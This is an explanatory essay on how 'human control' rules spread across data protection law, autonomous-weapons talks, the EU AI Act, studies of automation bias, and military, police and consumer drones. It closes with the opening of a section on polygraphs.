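The EU and Britain have both moved to loosen Article 22. Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided that they tell the person, let them object and offer a human review on request. The old restrictions mostly survive for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a decision with only a token human signature still counts as automated.

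The change moves human review from before the decision to after it. Under the old rule, a company usually needed a special justification for making a decision without a person. Under the new one, the applicant has to notice a bad decision and complain. People seldom complain if they don't know why they lost a loan or a job, or if they assume that the computer was right. The same Act rewrote the parallel provisions for the police. In some cases, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, it lets them act on an automated decision first and have a person reconsider it soon afterwards. One statute therefore extended the permission to ordinary and high-stakes uses together.

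In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower change as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 allows an automated decision when it is "necessary" for a contract, and lawyers have disagreed about whether that covers decisions a person could also have made. The proposal would settle the question in favour of companies. *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, lists the current Article 22 as still in force in the EU.

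### Human control over weapons

In November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a ship's defensive gun may need to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could respond.

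Five months later, in a paper on British policy, a small British campaign group called Article 36 asked for a stricter standard, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Putting a person at a control panel would not meet its standard if that person knew nothing about the target or had no time to think. The phrase soon became common at the United Nations, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what "meaningful" meant.

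There is little evidence that the campaigners took the idea from data protection law. Opponents of autonomous weapons do argue that a machine reduces a person to a set of data points, which resembles the fear the Commission expressed in 1990 when it wrote about the data shadow. But the argument from dignity is old enough that both groups could have reached it independently.

### The UN talks after November 2026

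The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 2026 the total had passed 70 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

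Delegates continued to disagree about the wording on control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes them debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which in effect combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts in March that nobody could be properly accountable without meaningful human control.

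The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account of the last day, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed a provision under which people would have reviewed AI-identified targets before an attack. They also cut requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and references to explainability and traceability, which are supposed to help people find out how a system chose a target and who was responsible. The report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

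The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged delegates in August not to narrow this definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the definition hard to apply to a modern network, in which one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a distant weapon may fire, and the parts involved can change from strike to strike. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon, and it would be just as hard to say where in the network the human should be.

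Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the convention's review conference ended on 21 November with governments agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a stronger text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement doesn't settle whether any future measures will be binding.

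In the United States, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, but IANS had found no new version by late September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

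Nine days after the conference in Geneva, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction, and Britain plans to pursue an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This kind of control is compatible with Britain's 2025 Act, because people can decide which systems to build and when to shut them down without deciding each loan application. The two uses of "human control" show that its meaning depends on what the human controls.

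### Control without a hand on the wheel

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what human control requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with the weapons debate and also applied their answer to self-driving cars. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this theory into two conditions for human control.

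The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second is *tracing*, which requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the conditions work. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as one kind of object and then as another, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have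 braked at any time, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

Tracking failed because the car didn't respond to a pedestrian in the road, although everyone involved wanted it to avoid killing pedestrians. Tracing is more complicated. Vasquez knew that others would hold her responsible, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But she hadn't designed the software and may not have known about the gap in it. The engineers knew more about the system but weren't in the car. Responsibility was split among people who each met part of the condition, so the car arguably failed this test as well, even though a human was at the controls.

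An ordinary automatic brake gives the opposite result. It acts without a person's approval, because waiting for approval would take too long. But it brakes for the reason the driver and the maker want it to, and if its maker has tested it and told drivers its limits, an accident can be traced to someone. On this theory, control doesn't require a person to decide anything when the machine acts, and a person's presence at the machine isn't enough for control.

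Critics can fairly ask whose reasons the system should track, because a driver in a hurry, a car maker afraid of lawsuits and a city with a speed limit want different things from the same car. Awkwardly for the campaigners who inspired the theory, a weapon that picks its own targets could pass both tests if it reliably followed its commander's reasons and the law, and if the commander understood it. Article 36 had asked for human control over each attack, but by the time the phrase was applied to cars, it no longer required a person to be involved in each decision.

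*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello et al., 2019) applied meaningful human control to surgery, arguing that a surgeon's role should vary with how much the robot does by itself. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) extended the concept to AI in general. Both papers cite the weapons debate, so this downward spread is documented. Only a phrase and a way of thinking spread, since neither paper obliges anyone to do anything.

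### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The phrase "meaningful human control" also influenced law indirectly. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission and included van den Hoven, published a statement that applied the principle to AI in general and noted that it had first been suggested for weapons. A second group of experts appointed by the Commission drew on that statement for its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements. The guidelines also cite Article 22 of the GDPR. The preamble of the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the seven requirements, and Article 14 makes human oversight a duty.

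The data protection rule and the weapons rule therefore both contributed to Article 14, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software for hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, border control, policing and courts. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its results and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires the organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

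Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these authorities are the most likely to use such a system. The idea that a human must decide, which campaigners developed to restrain armies, now binds banks and employers in Europe, but the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

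The duty isn't in force yet. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live face recognition by police in public |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most of the rest, including Article 14 |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, policing and courts |
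| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

Parliament and the member states agreed to the later dates in May 2026, in the part of the digital omnibus that deals with the AI Act. The Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Article 14 relies on a trained and alert person to notice when a machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some forbid decisions without a person, some stress the official's discretion and some require meaningful human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. Such policies can also do harm, because they make officials and the public comfortable with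 flawed software and shift the blame to the employee who used it.

One of the clearest tests comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted breast scans into standard categories of suspicion. They saw a suggested category for each scan, which they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The last column below shows what the results would mean for 1,000 scans if the program were wrong on 100 of them.

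| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | about 260 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | about 245 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% | about 215 |
| Program alone | | | 100 |

Even the most experienced readers missed more than half of the program's errors. They would also introduce about 160 new errors by rejecting good suggestions, so the final decisions would be worse than the program's. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so many of these errors wouldn't mean a missed cancer, and a program that was wrong more often would benefit more from review. But the calculation shows that a reviewer has to know when to disagree, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

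Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same problem more widely in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, the kind most oversight laws are written for. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to help. Oversight may therefore work worst where AI is most accurate, and more uses will fall into that group as AI improves.

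Reviewers also tend to follow biased advice from AI. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Participants picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates without AI or with a neutral one, but when the AI was severely biased, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

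Some studies have found that people don't always defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a pretrial risk assessment in about half of some 1,900 cases. The judge often departed from its recommendations, and seeing them didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. When people do reject a machine's advice, they often do so in the wrong cases.

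Outside experiments, workload may matter more than psychology. From 2014 Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In war the pace can be much faster. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. IANS, again citing the *Washington Post*, reports that an AI chatbot helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, although many people could have been checking them at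 once.

Accuracy isn't the only reason to want a person involved. Someone refused a loan may want to explain an unusual year to a person, and a defendant may feel that only a person has the right to judge them. Bygrave traces the European rule partly to this concern for dignity, which doesn't depend on error rates. But a signature does little for dignity if the person signing doesn't listen. The signer may also become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

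Better design can reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people wait for the AI's answer, or commit to their own before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. An office short of time would probably switch them off.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review both. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they catch its errors.

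## Drones in war, policing and everyday life

Arguments about meaningful human control usually concern weapons that would pick their own targets. Most drones so far have had a person at the controls, so the precedents they set are about who may fly them, where, and with what on board. The word "drone" covers two very different machines. The Predator, an American military plane about eight metres long, needs a runway and a ground crew. The quadcopter, which has four small propellers, fits in a rucksack and began as a toy. Predators spread from war to the US border, while quadcopters spread from hobbyists to insurgents, armies and the police.

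### From Afghanistan to the Arizona border

The US Air Force flew unarmed Predators over Bosnia in 1995 and test-fired missiles from one in early 2001. Currier (2023), in *After Action*, dates the first publicly known American drone strike to 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. In November 2002 a CIA Predator killed six men in a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. R&D World counts about 50 counterterrorism strikes of this kind between 2001 and 2008 and about 450 between 2009 and 2014.

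CBP, the US border agency, tested drones in Arizona in 2004 and bought its first Predator B the next year. The Air Force flies an armed version called the Reaper. CBP's first Predator B crashed near Nogales in April 2006. The pilot's console had frozen, and when he switched to the backup, a lever on it was set to shut off the fuel.

Local police soon borrowed the planes. In June 2011, during a North Dakota sheriff's standoff with an armed farming family over six stray cows, a CBP Predator showed him where the family's sons were and that they had put down their rifles. His officers then moved in to arrest them. A state judge rejected a request to dismiss the case over the drone's use. CBP later flew Predators over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and Los Angeles in 2025.

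CBP adopted the Predator without its missiles. In a 2010 report to Congress, the agency raised the possibility of fitting its Predators with "non-lethal weapons" to immobilise people, but when the report became public in 2013, it said it had no plans to do so. The planes were also poor value. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that they had flown about 5,100 hours in a year, against a goal of more than 23,000, at a cost of $12,255 an hour.

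Military drones were later used at home, as the boomerang thesis predicts, but killing with them was still permitted only abroad. CBP's use of Predators also did not make drones more a part of everyday life.

### Did other countries follow the American example?

In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012), John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged that with its drone strikes the American government was "establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He concluded that the United States had to meet high standards if it wanted others to meet them.

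He argued that the United States was legally in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and also had a right of self-defence. He said nothing in international law barred it from killing enemies far from a battlefield, at least if the country where they were had consented or was "unable or unwilling" to act against them.

Brennan's standards did not last as long as his legal argument. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that a strike outside a war zone would kill no civilians, but President Trump loosened the rules in 2017. *Proliferated Drones*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that secrecy about the strikes also set a dangerous precedent, because other governments could see the strikes but not the review that preceded them.

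"Precedent" has a more specific meaning in international law than in everyday speech. The UN Charter forbids one state to use force on another's territory without its consent, unless the Security Council approves or the state is defending itself under Article 51. Many lawyers accept self-defence before an attack happens, but only if the attack is imminent. Custom can change these rules when enough states act in a new way and believe that the law allows it.

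Currier argues that US officials spent twenty years widening the meaning of "imminent", and that other states' reactions to the killings of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 and the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022 suggest the wider meaning has entered customary law. Corten (2016), in *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test*, came to the opposite conclusion about that test, the other half of the American case. He examined the US campaign against Islamic State in Syria and found that states as a whole had not accepted the test, and that a large majority were probably not ready to.

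A survey on the legal site Lawfare lists ten of the UN's 193 members, including Britain, Russia, Turkey and Israel, as having explicitly endorsed the test. Some of the ten didn't need an American example. Russia claimed a right to strike Chechen fighters in Georgia in September 2002, two months before the American strike in Yemen. Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunisia in 1985, and the Security Council condemned the attack by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel was still criticising its targeted killings as extrajudicial, so if either country influenced the other, Israel more likely influenced the United States than the reverse.

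Several states have since struck suspected terrorists in other countries and explained why. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site, reproduces the letters in which Turkey and Egypt told the Council that they were acting in self-defence.

| Strike | Aircraft | Main grounds | American action cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in Syria, August 2015 | Drone | Self-defence against planned attacks in Britain | None |
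| Turkey in Iraq and Syria, April 2017 | Air force | Self-defence and the duty to fight terrorism | None |
| Egypt in Libya, May 2017 | Air force | Self-defence | None |
| India in Pakistan, February 2019 | Piloted jets | Preventing more attacks by a militant group | The raid that killed Osama bin Laden |
| Israel in Qatar, September 2025 | Piloted jets | Qatar was sheltering Hamas leaders | The war in Afghanistan and the bin Laden raid |

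Two of the five governments pointed to the American commando raid that killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. Neither had used a drone or mentioned one. Brookings' *New Delhi's Abbottabad Mission* had forecast that after the next attack from Pakistan, India would have to decide whether to mount a similar raid. The day after India's air strikes, its finance minister, Arun Jaitley, asked why India couldn't do what the American commandos had done, according to Firstpost's *If US SEALs can take out Osama in Abbottabad* (2019).

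Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went further. In the Washington Examiner's *Netanyahu invokes 9/11 to justify Qatar strike*, he says Israel did "exactly what America did". NDTV reports his complaint that other countries had applauded the killing of bin Laden and should now applaud Israel. Instead, the Security Council, with American support, condemned the strikes on Doha. Both leaders borrowed the permission to pursue terrorists into another country, which did not depend on the type of aircraft.

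Britain's strike looks most like an American one. An RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old British member of Islamic State, although Parliament had not authorised military action in Syria. *New technologies and legal justification*, a study of the British case, argues that weapons such as drones prompt new legal justifications, which can create new law.

The legal precedent for drone strikes is well documented, and it began outside Washington. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, published a list of factors for judging whether an attack is imminent, including its probability, its likely scale and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm. The US State Department's legal adviser adopted the list in 2016, Britain's attorney general in January 2017 and Australia's that April. Bethlehem had discussed the problem with government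 lawyers from several countries, so the allies seem to have worked together on the permission to strike. Britain has used that permission again. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows 'manifestly unlawful' US strike on civilians* reports that the defence secretary confirmed that an RAF Reaper carried out a strike in Syria in December 2022.

Sceptics base their case on what drones can do. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) look at six situations in which states or militants might use drones. Drones suit counterterrorism because places such as Yemen and the tribal areas of Pakistan have no serious air defences, but slow, low-flying aircraft don't last long against another state's armed forces. Horowitz and colleagues expected the gravest effects inside countries, since a ruler with drones needs fewer soldiers willing to fire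 on their fellow citizens. They note that autocrats are especially likely to seek armed drones.

Other states may use drones where drones work, whatever the United States did first, and the early record supports this view. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) lists Turkey's strikes on Kurdish militants, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State. Governments fighting rebels on their own soil don't need the American argument for strikes in other countries. A senior Chinese police official said in 2013 that his bureau had considered using a drone to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord hiding in Myanmar whom it wanted for the murder of 13 Chinese sailors, but had orders to take him alive.

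The United States has relied on its own precedent more than any other state has. In September 2025 it struck a boat that had left Venezuela, killing eleven people whom the president accused of smuggling drugs for a gang. A lawyer writing for Just Security objected that operations against suspected cartel members "stretch the applicable international law rules and their interpretation beyond recognition". The government called the alleged smugglers terrorists, a category of people it had been killing for two decades. This function creep within a high-stakes use is better documented than any spread of the precedent to other countries.

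### Why a cheap drone can fly

Little of the quadcopter's design comes from the Predator. Two of its propellers turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting forces cancel out. It moves forward by speeding up the rear pair, and turns by speeding up two propellers that spin in the same direction. It is unstable and would tip over almost at once without a small computer adjusting the motors hundreds of times a second.

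To do this, the computer has to know which way is up. A gyroscope measures how fast the drone is rotating, but its small errors accumulate. If it reads half a degree per second too high, the estimate of the drone's tilt will be 30 degrees wrong after a minute. An accelerometer senses gravity and doesn't drift, but the motors' vibration makes its readings jump about. A simple flight program blends the two:

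new angle = 0.98 × (old angle + gyroscope rate × time step) + 0.02 × accelerometer angle

At 100 updates a second, the faulty gyroscope adds about 0.005 degrees of error per update, while the blend removes 2% of the accumulated error, so the error settles at about a quarter of a degree. The program compares the estimated angle with the one the pilot wants and adjusts the motors in proportion to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

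Batteries were the other obstacle. The least power that can keep a drone hovering is

P = √(T³ ÷ 2ρA)

where T is its weight in newtons, ρ is the density of air and A is the area its propellers sweep. A 1.4-kilogram drone with four 24-centimetre propellers needs at least 76 watts, and about 150 in practice, because motors and propellers waste roughly half the energy. A lithium battery weighing under half a kilogram holds about 80 watt-hours, enough for half an hour. The nickel-cadmium batteries of older model aircraft would have lasted about ten minutes. The formula also shows what a weapon costs. Adding a half-kilogram grenade cuts the flight to about 20 minutes.

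Mobile phones made the parts for small drones cheap, because phone makers bought tiny gyroscopes, accelerometers, cameras, radio chips and satellite positioning receivers by the hundreds of millions. Apple put a gyroscope in the iPhone in 2010, the year the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a quadcopter that people steered with an iPhone. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which could hold its position using satellite signals. Chris Anderson, a magazine editor who founded an early drone company, called such parts "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars".

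In 2009, hobbyists began writing ArduPilot, a free program that can fly an aircraft along a planned route and that anyone may copy. Its developers promise not to help anyone turn it into a weapon, but an open licence can't require the same promise from users.

These cheap parts are the common cause of most of the developments described below. Farmers, film crews, police forces and militias could all afford a flying camera within a few years of each other, and none of them needed another's example. The military had contributed earlier, when the Pentagon built the GPS satellites.

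### Hobby drones go to war

Islamic State was filming with DJI quadcopters by 2014. In October 2016, according to Horowitz and colleagues, a cheap drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish soldiers. During the battle for Mosul that followed, Islamic State dropped grenades from quadcopters, and an American general recalled a day when the group had 70 drones in the air.

Ukrainian volunteers began flying consumer drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014. After the full invasion of 2022, soldiers on both sides used DJI camera drones to direct artillery and then to drop grenades. They also adapted racing drones, which are small, fast quadcopters that pilots steer through goggles showing the view from the machine. With an explosive attached, a racing drone costing a few hundred dollars can chase a vehicle. By 2024 Ukraine was making such drones by the million. Early in 2025 a senior Ukrainian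 lawmaker attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. That June, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 quadcopters into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers on their airfields, flying them with the help of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot.

Manufacturers' safeguards did not keep civilian drones out of war. In 2017 DJI programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but users removed the limits with altered software. When DJI stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, saying it opposed the use of its products in combat, buyers found dealers in other countries.

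The sceptics' forecast also held only partly in Ukraine. Horowitz and colleagues were right that large drones would be vulnerable to air defences. But they had expected drones to matter little in wars between states until newer types arrived, and had discussed small drones mainly as weapons for militants. In Ukraine, armies wanted small drones too, because losing one cost so little.

The Pentagon reached the same view in July 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. His order let colonels and navy captains buy them without going through the usual procurement offices, and every infantry squad was to have them by the end of fiscal 2026. In December the department opened a competition for $1 billion of one-way attack drones. It planned to start by buying 30,000 at about $5,000 each and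 finish by buying 150,000 at about $2,300 each.

Hegseth justified his order by citing the casualties in Ukraine, so the Pentagon was following another army. Only that last step, from one army to another, passes the test of citation. Over the previous decade, equipment and flying skills had spread from hobbyists to armies, but permission to use drones in war had not, because soldiers already had the authority to kill enemy soldiers.

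### Police drones and the rules of the air

Police quadcopters also come from the consumer market. In October 2018 the police in Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, began sending DJI drones to emergency calls. An officer at the station hears the call, launches a drone from a rooftop and streams the video to patrol officers before they arrive. Police forces call this a "drone as first responder" programme.

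American flight rules made Chula Vista's police drone programme hard to copy. Since 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let licensed pilots fly small drones for work under a rule called Part 107, normally below 400 feet and only where they can see the aircraft. An officer at a desk can't see a drone on the other side of town, so the police need a waiver. Chula Vista got its permission through an FAA test programme that included police and parcel-delivery companies at the same time.

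In April 2025 the FAA simplified the application for first-responder drone waivers. It had issued 976 waivers in the previous seven years and, according to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, issued more than 950 in the next eight months. Lipton (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held a waiver by February 2026.

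An agency with a waiver may not have a working programme. CJTTEC, a body that evaluates technology for American police forces, estimated that about 1,700 agencies had drones and several dozen ran first-responder programmes. It attributes the growth to cheaper drones, easier connection to police systems and looser FAA rules. The number of programmes is still rising. Tucson's police and fire departments have just started one and expect drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

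Police have also widened their use of drones. Forces justified their first drones as tools for dangerous events such as armed standoffs, but EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights that found many were responses to calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read number plates, has added the same ability to its drones. Some safeguards have spread from city to city with the drones. Many forces publish each flight's path and purpose, and California requires police to announce plans to acquire drones and get a policy approved before buying them.

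Businesses are waiting for Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 that would let them fly drones beyond the operator's view without individual waivers. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to transform logistics, infrastructure inspection and emergency response. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline is 7 December.

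Crewed aircraft normally have priority over drones, but the proposal's most disputed clause would in some circumstances require a small plane that doesn't broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone. The clause wouldn't apply when the plane is using an airport, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

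The police came before the delivery companies, but falling costs and a single regulator explain that order better than imitation of the police does. Congress ordered the FAA to write the business rule in 2024, before the surge in police waivers, and companies had been lobbying for it for years.

Ordinary drone flights may in turn make police surveillance easier to justify. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the US Supreme Court let officers look into a fenced yard from a plane without a warrant, because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it allowed the same from a helicopter at 400 feet, and the deciding vote depended on whether the public flew at that height often enough. If parcel drones become common over back gardens, the police can argue that nobody there reasonably expects privacy from above. Small everyday intrusions would then widen police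 powers, as Hartzog and colleagues warn.

Courts may also strengthen privacy protections in response to new surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore, whose police had hired piloted planes to photograph most of the city for hours a day. The camera's developer had earlier built a similar system for the war in Iraq. The judges relied on *Carpenter*, the decision that protected phone location records, and reasoned that weeks of such pictures reveal far more about people than a single flight over a garden.

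### Armed robots at home

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to a wall near him and detonated the explosive. This was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. Soldiers in Iraq had already strapped mines to small robots, but the Dallas police said they had worked out their plan in under half an hour. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

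Few police forces sought formal authority to kill with robots. San Francisco came closest, because a 2021 California law intended as a safeguard required police to get their governing body's approval to use military-style equipment, including robots. One city supervisor added a sentence to the draft policy forbidding robots to use force against people. The police replaced it with permission to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, but reversed themselves a week later after protests and national news coverage. The department had said it had no plans to give its robots guns and would use explosives only in extreme cases.

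Dallas was the obvious example for both sides, and it didn't help the police. The robot had spared officers a gunfight in a real emergency, but it had also killed someone. The permission also had to be in writing, so the supervisors could not approve it as a small extension of existing police practice. This case fits well with Volokh's observation that a first step can rouse opponents.

In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes the Taser stun weapon, announced that it would develop a small drone armed with a Taser to stop such attacks. Its ethics board had recently voted eight to four against even a limited police trial. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members still resigned because the company had gone ahead without them.

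US law had already restricted armed drones at home. In 2015 North Dakota limited police use of drones and banned lethal weapons on them, but legislators dropped a proposed ban on less lethal weapons, such as Tasers and tear gas, after police lobbying. In 2018 Congress made it illegal to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, but other companies still mounted rifles on four-legged robots for military trials.

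Hartzog and colleagues would call a camera drone a nick and an armed one a chop, and their theory predicts the difference in how the two spread. A drone that films a noisy party does no obvious harm, so more than a thousand agencies could get permission for such flights with little national argument, while a single armed robot in one city was enough to fill a public meeting.

The idea of an armed drone in schools has returned in a milder form. In 2025 Florida set aside more than half a million dollars to try out drones from a Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, in several school districts. Remote pilots would launch them from boxes inside the building and use sirens, strobe lights and pepper spray to distract or disable an attacker until the police arrived. FAA rules don't cover indoor flights.

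## Lie detectors and emotion recognition, allowed to governments and barred to employers

Lawmakers can keep a tool out of ordinary life by reserving it for the government. The United States did this in 1988 with the lie detector, which police had used first and private employers had then adopted on a much larger scale. The European Union did something similar in 2025 with software that infers emotions.

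### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records how a person's body reacts to questions, and an examiner then infers whether the person is lying. The machine itself doesn't measure deception, as the US National Research Council explained in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Current models typically record breathing at the chest and abdomen, blood volume and pulse, and the electrical properties of the skin, which change with sweat.

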